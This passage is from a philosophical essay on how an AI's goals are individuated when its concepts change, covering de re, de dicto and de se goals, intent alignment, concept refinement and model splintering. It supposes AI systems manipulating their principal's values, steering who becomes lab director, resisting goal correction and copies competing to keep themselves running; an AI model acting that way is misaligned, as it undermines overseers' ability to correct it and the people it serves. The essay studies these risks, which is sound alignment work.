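Two events would distinguish these wants. If another customer buys the coat in the window, Charley can no longer satisfy either of the specific wants, but he can still satisfy the non-specific ones. Learning something new about Bill's coat gives Charley a reason to reconsider only if he was already thinking of Bill's coat. The specific transparent want is usually called "de re" and the non-specific opaque want "de dicto". The other two combinations have no traditional names.

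Linguists widely accept three of Fodor's readings, but Szabó, in *Specific, Yet Opaque*, reports a consensus that the specific opaque one is an illusion. Suppose Mary wants a particular coat that she wrongly thinks is inexpensive. If the reading existed, one could say "Mary wants to buy an inexpensive coat, but it is actually quite expensive", but this sounds contradictory. Szabó defends the reading with a different kind of example. Alex looks through photographs of his neighbours and identifies some of them as terrorists, including eleven who live across the street. He doesn't count them, and they may all be innocent. A police officer who did count them can truly report that Alex believes that eleven terrorists live across the street from him, even though the number comes from the officer and only Alex needs to think they are terrorists.

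An agent can be in the fourth state whichever side of this dispute is right, because the dispute is about what English sentences can mean. A quality-control robot might set out to scrap eleven particular valves because it has classified each as faulty. If an engineer says that the robot wants to scrap eleven faulty valves, the engineer has supplied the count, but "faulty" reflects the robot's classification, and the valves may be fine. Anyone who describes an AI's goal has to be clear about which words reflect the AI's own concepts.

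### Serving the lab director

Fodor found the same independence in phrases that describe a single person, such as "the man who stole his car". "The lab director" is another. Suppose a laboratory gives an AI assistant the goal of serving the lab director, who is Ana, and the board later replaces her with Ben. If the goal is de re, it was to serve Ana, and the AI keeps serving her. If it is de dicto, it was to serve whoever is director, and the AI now serves Ben.

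The AI has kept its goal in both cases, though someone who sees it turn from Ana to Ben might think otherwise. A goal of serving whoever is director has the same intension before and after the board's decision, but it picks out a different person afterwards.

The two goals create different risks. An AI that serves Ana might send her the laboratory's data after she has left, or work to prevent her dismissal. An AI that tries to serve whoever is director as well as possible has a reason to influence who gets the job. For example, if Ana asks for experiments that usually fail and Ben would ask only for tidy spreadsheets, the AI would serve the director better if Ben had the job.

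Fodor's question about whose words we are using matters here too. The designers may say that the AI serves the lab director when the AI represents its principal as "whoever carries badge 17" and so would serve a thief who took the badge. If Ana hands over her badge along with her job, the AI will serve Ben, and the designers will conclude that they built the de dicto goal. If she keeps the badge, the AI will keep serving her, and it will look as if they built the de re goal.

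A goal can also concern an office rather than the person who holds it. Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, discusses the sentence "Harry wants to be the mayor of Kenai". On a de re reading, Harry wants to be identical to a particular person, who happens to be mayor. On a de dicto reading, he wants to be identical to the mayor, whoever that is. But on the most natural reading, he just wants to hold the office. Similarly, an assistant that serves whoever is director might book Ana's family holiday while she is director, but an assistant that serves the office would carry out only her official instructions.

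### Doing what Ana wants

Suppose Ana is still the director, and the AI's goal is to do what she wants. At first the AI has a crude concept of wanting, on which Ana wants something if and only if she asks for it. She asks for acetone to clean an instrument. The AI knows that acetone would dissolve the instrument's plastic seals, but Ana doesn't. If she knew, she would ask for ethanol. Later the AI adopts a better concept, on which Ana wants whatever she would ask for if she were informed.

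Whether this changes what the AI orders depends on how it holds the goal. The goal may be de re, directed at the items Ana wanted when the AI drew up its list. If the goal is de dicto, it may incorporate the crude definition, so that the AI aims to do whatever she asks for, or it may use whatever concept of wanting the AI currently has.

| The AI's goal | At first | After its concept of wanting improves | If instead Ana learns about the seals and asks for ethanol |
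|---|---|---|---|
| Get the items on the list | Acetone | Acetone | Acetone |
| Do whatever Ana asks for | Acetone | Acetone | Ethanol |
| Do whatever Ana wants, by the AI's current concept | Acetone | Ethanol | Ethanol |

Only the goal in the last row changes its target when the AI's concept of wanting improves. Ana would presumably be glad of this change, but a worse concept could redirect the AI just as easily. Whether the AI has kept its goal depends on whether its concept of wanting was about informed requests all along.

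The phrase "what Ana wants" is also ambiguous about time and circumstance. Like the water goal in the Twin Earth case, it can be *rigid* and pick out what Ana in fact wants now, even when the AI considers situations in which she would want something else. It can also be *non-rigid* and pick out whatever she wants in the situation the AI is considering.

Suppose Ana values a vaccine at 10 and a tidy database at 1. The AI has a 0.2 chance of producing the vaccine and is sure it can tidy the database. It could also persuade Ana to value the tidy database at 10. If the goal is non-rigid, persuading her and then tidying the database scores 10. If the goal is rigid, persuading her doesn't raise the score, so tidying the database scores 1, and trying for the vaccine has an expected score of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

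A rigid goal removes the incentive to manipulate Ana, but the AI will also ignore her if she changes her mind for good reasons. A compromise would let new evidence change the target but exclude changes that come from pressure by the AI, though it is difficult to say which changes are which. Even with a rigid goal, the AI may not know what Ana wants now and may have reason to ask her.

The same ambiguity affects an agent that pursues "what I value". If the phrase is non-rigid, the agent might welcome a switch to an easier goal, as Everitt and colleagues warned. If the phrase is rigid, the agent judges the future by what it values now. Some philosophers treat the word "right" similarly. On their view, our considered desires determine which things "right" refers to, but the word still refers to those same things when we describe worlds where people desire something else. Murder would therefore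 still be wrong in a world where people had come to desire it.

### Two readings of "aligned"

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told AXRP (2021) that by alignment he meant "intent alignment", which an AI has if it is trying to do what we want it to do. When he proposed a similar definition in 2018, he specified that he intended it de dicto. In his example, an AI thinks that its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned, because it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the de re reading it isn't aligned, because the operator wants oranges and the AI isn't trying to get any.

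Christiano's definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge. He compared the AI to a human assistant who tries hard but sometimes misunderstands. Learning more about the operator's tastes makes the assistant more useful without making it more aligned. An aligned AI would also try to find out what the operator wants, and would ask about apples and oranges when the answer mattered enough to justify the interruption. He thought the de re reading was defensible but liked it less because it would bring in problems that he considered less urgent and that probably need different techniques.

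The de dicto reading also handles coincidences better. An AI might bring the operator oranges because its goal is to move oranges into kitchens. It is trying to do something the operator wants, so it passes the de re test here. It fails the de dicto test because it isn't trying to do whatever the operator wants, and it will keep bringing oranges after the operator stops wanting them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, objected that Christiano's definition excludes urgent problems from "alignment" and suggests that they matter less. His examples included helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. He worried that even an AI with good motives could corrupt its users' values, for instance by giving them power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or by producing persuasive but wrong arguments. He also pointed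 out that others had already used "aligned" for systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. "Reliably" suggests the de re reading, since most people would call an AI that correctly buys oranges the more reliable one. Readers who knew the broader usage might therefore mistake optimism about Christiano's research for optimism about the whole problem.

Christiano replied that no useful definition could forbid every harmful subgoal, because that would require perfect empirical knowledge. He agreed that a definition shouldn't be used to settle which problems come first, and said he wanted to keep the problems separate so that people could compare them. Part of the disagreement was about the word "want". Dai had described an operator who wants something harmful because he is wrong about his own values. Christiano explained he meant "want" in an idealised sense, which already allows for such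 mistakes. Dai answered that most people would not hear the word that way. He said most of his worry would go away if Christiano consistently called his aim "de dicto value alignment".

Christiano had the better case for separating motive from knowledge, since engineers would repair a mistaken belief and a bad motive in different ways. But his definition works only if the AI's concept of wanting is close enough to ours. An AI that buys apples because it is wrong about the operator's tastes can correct itself with more evidence, but an AI that defines wanting as asking sees no mistake when it orders acetone, because by its own concept it is doing what Ana wants. Christiano acknowledged that "what H wants" (H is the operator) is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. Until someone clarifies it, the de dicto reading doesn't determine whether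 the acetone AI is aligned.

### Smith's fetishism objection

In ethics, de dicto motivation has a bad reputation, largely because of Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith began by observing that a good person's motives change with her moral judgments. Suppose a good and strong-willed person intends to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for another. She will then be motivated to vote for the second party.

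Smith compared two explanations of her new motive. The first is that a moral judgment can motivate a rational person by itself, so her new judgment gives her the new motive directly. The second is that moral judgments motivate only with the help of a separate desire, so she must have had a standing desire to do whatever is right, from which she derives the new motive. Smith argued that the second explanation misdescribes good people. In Smith's view, they care directly about their friends, their children and honesty, and someone who cared about these only as instances of doing right would have a fetish for rightness.

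Hallvard Lillehammer replied that wanting to do right de dicto is sometimes admirable, as when a person's direct concerns fail and only the thought that an act is wrong holds her back. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argued that a desire to be moral can lead someone to develop direct concerns, which need not remain merely a means to that end. James Dreier suggested a second-order desire to desire whatever is right, which would lead a person who makes a new moral judgment to care directly about something new. These replies show that de dicto motivation is not always a fault, but Smith's view remains plausible for someone who has no other motive.

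An AI with the de dicto goal of doing what Ana wants resembles Smith's fetishist in having no direct interest in clean instruments or vaccines. That might make it a poor friend, but it also makes it easier to correct. If its goal were to obtain acetone, learning that Ana preferred ethanol would give it no reason to stop pursuing acetone, and Omohundro's argument implies that it would resist attempts to change that goal. With the de dicto goal, learning this changes only the AI's belief about how to achieve what it already wants.

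Smith's objection still points to a weakness in making doing what Ana wants the AI's only goal. If the AI misunderstood what that meant, nothing else would restrain it. An AI that also cared directly about Ana's health would have a reason not to wear her out by trying to persuade her. Under Dreier's proposal, the AI would acquire direct concerns like this and replace them as it learned more. That might offer both advantages, but an AI that held those concerns strongly enough might begin to protect them, and would then be harder to correct.

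### What a report of a desire leaves out

In 2013 Fara argued that a true report of a desire can leave out much of what it would take to satisfy it, so something can fit the reported description without being what the person wants. For example, Fiona wants to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow wouldn't satisfy her desire, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. The same caution applies to Quine's case, since a sloop with a hole in its hull would relieve slooplessness but probably wouldn't please the buyer.

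Fara's claim conflicts with the common assumption that if someone wants p, she has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where p is true. Critics dispute Fara's intuitions about when people have got what they want, so Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue against the assumption without relying on those intuitions. In their example, Millie says she wants to drink milk, but the only milk she thinks she can get is the spoiled milk in the refrigerator, and she leaves it there. If any milk would satisfy her desire, she would be disposed to do what she believes will lead to her drinking milk, but she isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk. So she wants to drink milk, but has no desire that just any milk would satisfy.

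One could object that Millie spoke loosely and really wants only fresh milk. The philosopher David Braun, who defends a version of the common assumption, distinguishes what a speaker says from what she asserts. Sarah, a teacher, might say that she wants everyone to arrive on time but assert only that she wants her students to. Millie might likewise say something false and assert something true. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that Sarah, if pressed, would take her words back and admit that she doesn't want everyone in the world to arrive on time. Millie would not need to take anything back, because it is true both that she wants milk and that she wants fresh milk, just as someone can live both in Paris and in one of its districts.

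A different objection is that Millie does want milk of any kind, but wants even more to avoid illness and a nasty taste. Suppose she has a pill that makes spoiled milk harmless and tasteless. If the objection is right, she should now drink the spoiled milk, but if her desire was for fresh milk, she may still leave it alone. An engineer could run this sort of test directly on an AI by removing the side effects of an outcome and seeing whether the AI then pursues it.

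The gap between a desire and its report creates opposite problems for programmed and trained systems. A utility function that counts glasses of milk drunk will count spoiled milk, whatever the programmer had in mind. A system that has learned to fetch milk may also have learned conditions that the report "fetches milk" leaves out. Two trained systems can fit the same report and still differ over spoiled milk, so matching reports are weak evidence that the goals are the same.

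### Goals about oneself

Some goals are about the agent that has them. Suppose an AI that manages a computer's memory finds that process 41 is wasteful and aims to shut it down. The AI is process 41 but doesn't know this. It has a de re goal about itself, but it doesn't think "I should shut myself down". Goals that the agent would express with "I" or "my" are *de se*, "about oneself". David Lewis proposed in 1979 that the content of such attitudes depends on an individual as well as a situation. In the earlier notation, a de se goal is a function g(w, i), where i is the agent that has the goal.

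The difference shows up when an AI is copied. Suppose an AI runs on server 1 and has a goal that its designers call "my survival". An engineer copies it to server 2, and then has to switch off either the original or the copy. The label "my survival" could refer to at least three goals.

| Goal | Which server the AI on server 1 would switch off | Which server the AI on server 2 would switch off |
|---|---|---|
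| The AI on server 1 keeps running (de re) | Server 2 | Server 2 |
| At least one AI with this code keeps running (de dicto) | Either | Either |
| I keep running (de se) | Server 2 | Server 1 |

With the de se goal, the two AIs compete even though they have the same code, because each supplies itself as i in the function g. Bostrom's suggestion that software agents need not care about any particular copy fits the de dicto goal but not the de se one. So an agent can't always protect its goal by copying itself. If its goal is "that I have the most money", a perfect copy would compete with it.

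## When a concept is divided or its boundary redrawn

Suppose the designers know that the diamond AI's goal is de re. It wants diamond itself, however its model describes diamond, and it values each unit at 1. The AI then learns that carbon atoms differ in weight. Nearly all are carbon-12, with six neutrons, and a few are carbon-13, with seven. This is a refinement, because everything that counted as diamond still does, but the AI now has two kinds of diamond to value instead of one.

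### One equation for two values

Natural diamond contains about 99 atoms of carbon-12 for every atom of carbon-13. Let a be the value of a unit of pure carbon-12 diamond and b the value of a unit of pure carbon-13 diamond, and suppose that the value of a mixture is the sum of the values of its parts. Natural diamond then keeps its old value if

0.99a + 0.01b = 1

This equation has infinitely many solutions, since the AI could pick any a and set b = 100 − 99a. Three of them are:

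| What counts | a | b | 100 units of natural diamond | 60 units of pure carbon-13 diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally | 1 | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Only carbon-12 | 1.0101 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Only carbon-13 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 6,000 |

An AI that can't separate isotopes will behave the same way whichever solution it adopts. But given a choice between the two batches in the table, an AI that counts only carbon-13 will take the 60 units, while AIs that adopt the other two solutions will take the 100. The AI that counts only carbon-13 will then have reason to spend most of its resources on isotope separation.

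The rarer a kind is, the less the old value constrains its value. If no kind has negative value, a kind that makes up a share s of natural diamond could be worth anything from 0 to 1/s per unit. The limit is 100 for carbon-13 and would be a million for a kind that made up one part in a million. The designers might never have noticed such a kind, but a capable AI could manufacture it in bulk.

There is a good argument for valuing the two kinds of diamond equally if the AI should keep every verdict it used to give. The old utility function gave 1 to each unit of diamond, whatever its composition. A stone with 2 per cent carbon-13 was therefore worth 1 per unit, so 0.98a + 0.02b = 1, and the only solution that fits both this equation and the one for the average unit is a = b = 1. But the old function treated the two kinds alike because the model couldn't represent the difference, and the AI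 had never judged the difference unimportant.

A hospital AI might value each quiet hour a patient spends in bed, then learn to distinguish sleeping patients from those who are awake but paralysed by a drug. Valuing both kinds of hour equally would preserve all its old verdicts, but nobody at the hospital would want it to do that. Keeping every old verdict is sensible when a new distinction doesn't matter, so someone has to judge whether it matters before adopting that policy.

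The laws that link old categories to new ones in Pärnpuu's easy cases are called *bridge laws*. The isotope case has a simple one: something is diamond in the old sense if and only if it is made of carbon-12, carbon-13 or a mixture of them in the diamond structure. This law settles which new things fall under the old concept, but it does not determine a and b, so the question of value can remain unresolved even when the question of reference is easy.

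### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Arbital's discussion of the diamond AI raises a harder case, carbon-14. Its atoms have two more neutrons than carbon-12 atoms and form the same kind of chemical bonds, but they are radioactive and decay into nitrogen over thousands of years. This gives an AI that wants diamond to last a reason to avoid carbon-14, but it doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 crystal counts as diamond before it decays. Mined diamonds contain practically no carbon-14, so the value of natural diamond sets no useful limit on how much a carbon-14 crystal could be worth.

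Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which is about how much we should care about chimpanzees, not how to define a word. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds have parts, and chimpanzees have some of them. They can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language. Two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee matters.

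Arbital concludes that redefining a category in terms of its parts can decide a question of value. If a programmer redefines carbon as "nuclei with six protons", she includes carbon-14, but adding "and six neutrons" excludes it. With either definition, she might believe she was only updating the physics. Likewise, someone who redefines "person" as a list of brain regions and abilities has taken a position on whether chimpanzees are people, even if she didn't think about them.

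Arbital suggests separating out a formal part of the problem, in which the AI would carry the clear cases over to the new model, recognise the unclear ones and refer them to the programmers. This would stop the AI from deciding the unclear cases by accident. But the programmers may have no answer ready. Someone who asked for diamonds has probably never considered whether she wanted radioactive ones, so her reply might be a new decision rather than a report of what she wanted all along.

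### Learning a final goal

The same problem arises for artificial goals that look much simpler than human values. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers an AI built to maximize the number of paperclips. He asks whether it should count staples, C-clamps, paperclips 20 nanometres long, paperclips that would snap at a touch, or paperclips in a computer simulation. He also asks whether an object is still a paperclip if it could never clip anything because the AI has turned all the paper and people into more paperclips. If paperclips must have some chance of being useful, the AI is much less dangerous.

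Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but Petersen thinks many would always remain, so the AI would have to learn the rest of its goal. He sets out an argument, which he calls *Hume's dilemma*, that such learning is impossible. If the AI revises its final goal for a reason, it is judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the revision is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything.

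The dilemma explains why the isotope problem is easy for instrumental goals. If the AI wanted diamond only to make drill bits, it could test both kinds and value each by how well it drilled. If diamond is a final goal, the AI has no further purpose to test them against.

Petersen's answer draws on *specificationism*, a view in ethics that he traces to Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Elijah Millgram. Specificationists hold that some practical reasoning makes a vague end more definite. Someone who wants a good holiday may work out that, for her, this means a week of walking in the hills. The week of walking is not a means to a separately defined good holiday, and it need not be a different end that replaces her original one. If an AI can reason this way, then valuing the two isotopes could be part of finding out what its goal is. This leaves open whether the result is still the same goal.

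To escape Hume's dilemma, the AI needs a standard for choosing between specifications that isn't itself a goal. Petersen proposes overall coherence. The AI would look for the beliefs and goals that best support one another, any of which it could revise. He thinks this standard is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal.

### Whether coherence picks one answer

Coherence does rule out some specifications. An AI can't coherently both demand and prohibit paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres, to take Petersen's example, and it shouldn't aim to make them from a material it believes doesn't exist. But the three valuations in the isotope table pass this test. Each ranks outcomes consistently, fits everything known about carbon and preserves the value of natural diamond.

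A richer notion of coherence might choose between them. Petersen quotes Millgram's remark that coherence is itself vague and needs specifying, and leans towards using *minimum description length*, which favours the theory with the shortest statement. This would probably favour equal values, because "six protons" is shorter than "six protons and six neutrons". However, the result depends on the vocabulary. In a language with one word for carbon-12, one for carbon-13 and none for carbon in general, saying that both count would take longer than saying that only carbon-12 does. Brevity would also favour equal values for the hospital AI, which would then treat paralysed patients as if they were asleep.

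In Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, he concedes that an agent can't seek coherence purely for its own sake, because there must already be some aims to make coherent. He illustrates how several aims might combine with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines these scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
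|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. The weights have the same role as a and b in the isotope problem. The scores are fixed, and the choice depends on how much each score counts.

Petersen doesn't think the choice of weights is arbitrary. People agonise over such decisions because they believe one combination really would be better for them. He suggests this points to a further, underspecified value, such as happiness, that the simpler aims together make up. This is plausible for Raiffa, who had a lifetime of likes and dislikes to consult. He and his wife tested their decision by committing to it informally and seeing how they slept for a week. A diamond AI may have no comparable reactions to isotopes, in which case it would have nothing to discover.

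As a remedy, Petersen proposes giving an AI many simple aims, with rules for how they constrain one another, so that it has to work out the complex value underlying them. More aims would rule out more specifications of that value. But the designers would have to choose the aims and the rules, and Petersen admits that the right combination would be hard to find and that there might be only one chance to try it with a superintelligence.

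Petersen's earlier paper goes further and argues that an AI seeking coherence would look to its designers' purposes. He reasons that an AI still learning its goal must cooperate with its future versions, which will continue its project, and that it should regard its designers as earlier contributors to the same project. It would therefore conclude that it ought to make useful paperclips. But an AI could understand why people wanted paperclips without giving their reasons any weight. If it did give them weight, it would already have an aim of carrying on its designers' project, and by Hume's dilemma that aim would be its real final goal. Petersen himself put the probability that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent.

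### What stays fixed when awareness grows

Decision theorists study a similar change called *awareness growth*, in which an agent comes to consider possibilities it hadn't before. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, distinguish two forms. In *expansion*, the agent recognises a further value that a known variable could take, as when a new parent discovers a degree of tiredness she hadn't known existed. In *refinement*, the agent recognises a new variable, as when she realises that her enjoyment of parenthood depends on how sociable her child is. Discovering isotopes is also a refinement, because the number of neutrons is a new variable. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that awareness growth in general consists in being able to discern more.

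The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed an influential theory of how an agent should respond when it gains new possibilities to consider. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence eliminates possibilities and the agent redistributes their probability among those that remain. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010), the agent takes probability for the new possibilities from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Suppose a shipping AI gives a probability of 0.6 to a ship arriving on time and 0.4 to it arriving late. It then learns that the port might close, and gives that a probability of 0.1. Its other probabilities become 0.54 and 0.36, which are still in the ratio 3 to 2.

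The theory includes no account of where the 0.1 comes from. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory also has no account of where an agent's initial probabilities come from.

They handle values with an axiom they call *invariant risk preferences*. It requires the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes to stay the same as its awareness grows. If U is the old utility function and U* the new one, it follows that they can be scaled so that

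U*(p) = U(p) for every lottery p over the old outcomes

In their theory, refinement divides the possible states of the world but not the outcomes, so it doesn't directly cover an outcome such as "one unit of diamond" that turns out to have two kinds. But one can extend it by treating a unit of diamond as a lottery with a 0.99 chance of being carbon-12 diamond and a 0.01 chance of being carbon-13 diamond. The axiom keeps the value of the lottery at 1, and expected utility theory then gives 0.99a + 0.01b = 1. The diamond AI already had this equation, and the theory doesn't supply a second one.

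In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster complained that even a complete map of a consumer's preferences among existing goods gives no information about the map that will replace it when a new good appears. Karni and Vierø (2013) quote him in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* and respond that their theory does preserve attitudes to risk and the relative likelihoods of old events. This is a fair answer for choices among the old goods, but Lancaster's complaint still holds for the value of the new one.

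A later model by Karni and Vierø (2016) allows an agent to assign utility to outcomes that it can't yet describe. The theory derives this utility from the agent's choices, so it could describe how a particular AI values those outcomes, but it couldn't help an AI that was still trying to decide.

Even the rule about probabilities depends on how one describes the old possibilities. The philosopher Richard Bradley has defended a similar conservative rule, and Mahtani has objected to such rules with an example. A guest in a shared flat hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or the tenant, Bob. For him, "Bob" and "a tenant" pick out the same possibility. Then it occurs to him that there may be a second tenant. If that tenant might be the singer, the guest can keep the landlord as likely as Bob or as likely as "a tenant", but not both. The diamond AI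 has the same problem with values, since "carbon crystal" and "crystal of atoms with the usual weight" used to be interchangeable and no longer are.

### Deferring to a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson ask what an agent should do when it expects its awareness to grow but can't say how. They are answering the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argued that nobody can choose rationally whether to have a child, because one can't know beforehand what parenthood is like. They propose that the agent should defer to a version of itself that is more aware but otherwise no different. If it is unsure what that self would think, it should take an average. In simplified notation, the present value of an outcome x is

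v(x) = Σ P(vᵢ) × vᵢ(x)

where each vᵢ is a value function the agent might have later, and P(vᵢ) is the probability that it will have it.

Suppose the diamond AI doesn't yet know about isotopes but expects better instruments to reveal kinds of diamond that it can't now describe. Someone offers it 60 units from an unusual mine. It thinks its better-informed self will value the batch at 60 with probability 0.5, at 0 with probability 0.3 and at 6,000 with probability 0.2. It therefore values the batch now at 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 6,000 = 1,230.

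The formula holds only if the agent is sure that its awareness will grow and that nothing else about it will change. The agent must also expect its probabilities for the relevant events to stay the same, and be indifferent to which value function it ends up with. Omohundro's goal-protecting agents would not be indifferent, because they judge a future value function by what it would lead them to do.

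The proposal is a reasonable answer to Paul, since a parent can learn something about parenthood that bears on what she cares about. It helps the diamond AI less, because it works backwards from later values to present ones. Once the instruments have revealed carbon-13, the AI is the more aware self, and it still has to choose a and b. Steele and Stefánsson don't claim to help with that choice. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they say they take an agent's basic values as given and leave the analysis of them to others.

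### The planets before and after Copernicus

When a concept is divided, each new category maps to the old one that contains it. For example, carbon-12 diamond and carbon-13 diamond both map to "diamond". When a concept's boundary is redrawn, such a mapping may not exist, because a new category may not fit within any single old one.

For Ptolemy and most astronomers before Copernicus, the planets were the bodies that wander against the fixed stars: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. After Copernicus, the planets were the bodies that orbit the Sun, which removed the Sun and Moon from the list and added Earth.

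Suppose an AI has the goal of photographing every planet and scores 1 for each. Under the old concept, a photograph of Mars is worth 1 and a photograph of Earth is worth 0. If the AI now assigns a single value p to a photograph of any planet in the new sense, which includes Earth, then keeping its old verdicts requires p = 1 for Mars and p = 0 for Earth. No value of p meets both requirements, whereas in the isotope case too many valuations fit the old verdicts.

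The AI could avoid the contradiction by keeping more detailed information than its two categories provide. It could still define the old planets in Copernican terms, as the bodies that appear from Earth to move against the fixed stars. But it would have to decide whether to go on using the old concept. It could photograph the seven old planets, the six new ones, the five on both lists or the eight on at least one.

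If the designers wanted the photographs for a calendar based on the night sky, the old list is probably better. If they wanted to compare worlds that orbit the Sun, the new list is better. Again, an AI with an instrumental goal can choose by considering what the goal is for, but a final goal may not give it any such guidance. After a refinement, the AI has a cautious default, which is to give all the new kinds the same value and keep every earlier verdict. It has no such default here, because adopting the new concept of a planet means reversing some of those verdicts. The same problem arises on a larger scale for translation maps, which carry a utility function from one whole model to another.

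One could say that "planet" always referred to the kind of thing that Mars and Jupiter really are, and that Ptolemy was wrong to count the Sun as one. On this account, the AI would be correcting a mistake by dropping the Sun from its list. One could also say that "planet" meant "wanderer" and that Ptolemy was right. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held a third view in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), that the Copernicans changed the meaning of "planet" so that it would go on marking useful distinctions. If Kuhn was right, the old concept doesn't determine what the AI should photograph.

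### Concepts without a complete boundary

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts are incomplete in this way. He asked what we would say about a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but gave off a new kind of radiation. Our current use of the word "gold" doesn't settle whether this substance is gold, so we would have to decide. Waismann called this incompleteness *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about ordinary piles of sand, and a rule about the number of grains would settle those disagreements. "Gold" may have no unclear cases at present, but no definition can provide for every case that might arise.

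If Waismann was right, programmers can't finish Petersen's list of questions about paperclips. His view also causes trouble for the same-intension standard, which compares goals by their verdicts in every possible situation. A goal stated in open-textured concepts is a partial function, meaning it has no verdict in some situations. One could restrict the comparison to situations where both goals have verdicts, but then many different ways of extending the diamond goal to the undecided situations would count as the same goal as the original.

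Chalmers's account of primary intensions suggests a reply, because a rational thinker's considered judgment about a strange case could fill many of the gaps.

Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) describes an imaginary isolated community whose members have never seen anything fly except birds and similar animals. When an aeroplane passes overhead, they call it a bird. If they had first found the same plane crashed in the jungle, with its crew living inside it, they would have called it a kind of house and denied that it was a bird. In either case they would believe that they were using "bird" as they always had, and it is hard to find anything in their earlier usage that makes one verdict correct.

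Someone who knew all the facts might still prefer one verdict, and most of us would say that a plane isn't a bird. But we already have a word for planes, so our confidence doesn't show what the islanders' word meant before they saw a plane.

The same accident could lead two copies of the diamond AI to use "carbon" differently. One copy first encounters carbon-13 in chemical experiments, where the isotope behaves almost exactly like carbon-12, so the copy treats both as carbon. The other first encounters carbon-13 while using a device that sorts atoms by weight, so it treats the isotope as a contaminant. Each later learns everything the other knows, but keeps its own usage and reports that it is still making diamond. An engineer could look for this problem by giving several copies the same evidence in different orders. If they disagreed, the original concept probably hadn't settled the question.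 Agreement would be weaker evidence that it had, because all the copies might share a bias from training.

### Model splintering

Armstrong calls the general problem *model splintering*. His 2020 essay considers AIs that move from one imperfect model of the world to another, in which features or rewards defined in the old model no longer have a clear meaning. A reward function splinters when it has several reasonable extensions to the new model and they disagree. The diamond goal splinters when the new model distinguishes isotopes of carbon, and the goal of photographing planets splinters when the new model classifies Earth as a planet and the Sun as a star.

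Under Armstrong's approach, the AI would detect that its goal had splintered, list the plausible extensions, and then act more conservatively or ask for guidance. It could do this even if the old concept didn't determine which extension was right. The diamond AI's choice between its two batches would then depend on how conservative it was. If it averaged the three valuations, the natural diamond would score 100 and the 60 units of carbon-13 diamond would score (60 + 0 + 6,000) / 3 = 2,020, so it would take the carbon-13. If it compared the lowest scores instead, it would take the natural diamond, which scores 100 under all three valuations because they agree on diamond of that composition. The carbon-13's lowest score is 0.

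However, caution can lead the AI to make much less diamond. Suppose it could make 1,000 units of pure carbon-12 diamond instead of 100 units of natural diamond. The larger batch is worth 1,000 if both isotopes count, about 1,010 if only carbon-12 counts, and nothing if only carbon-13 counts. An AI that judges options by their worst case will refuse the larger batch, although hardly any designer would want it to. The designers could prevent this by removing the carbon-13 valuation from the list, but the AI's old goal doesn't require this, since that valuation also gives natural diamond its old value of 1.

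## When the whole model of the world is replaced

Armstrong's approach requires a list of plausible extensions of the old goal. After its model is replaced, an AI may be unable to produce even one, because none of its old categories appear in the new model. De Blanc describes an agent meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It has learned classical physics, so it calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that has no atoms among its basic objects, it can't calculate how good any state is.

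His remedy is a *translation map*, a function φ that takes each state of the new ontology, O₁, to a counterpart in the old one, O₀. To evaluate a new state, the agent translates it into the old model and applies its old utility function to the result:

old utility function: U: O₀ → ℝ

translation map: φ: O₁ → O₀

new utility function: U∘φ: O₁ → ℝ

A new state may have no exact counterpart, so φ is *stochastic*, meaning that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. If φᵢⱼ is the probability that old state i is the counterpart of new state j, the utility of new state j is the weighted average Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i). Designers could calculate such maps for many models before switching the agent on, so that it would already have a utility function for any of them it later adopted. But they would need a rule for choosing φ.

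### Choosing the map by prediction

De Blanc's rule covers *finite state models*, which have a finite set of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. A matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action x, and a matrix A contains the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has the same sensors and the same possible actions whichever model it uses, so the two models have at least these in common.

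De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions:

- It depends only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states.
- If the two models have exactly the same structure, it pairs their states one to one and preserves that structure.
- If they have nearly the same structure, it comes close to doing so.

He expects the last condition to matter in practice because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

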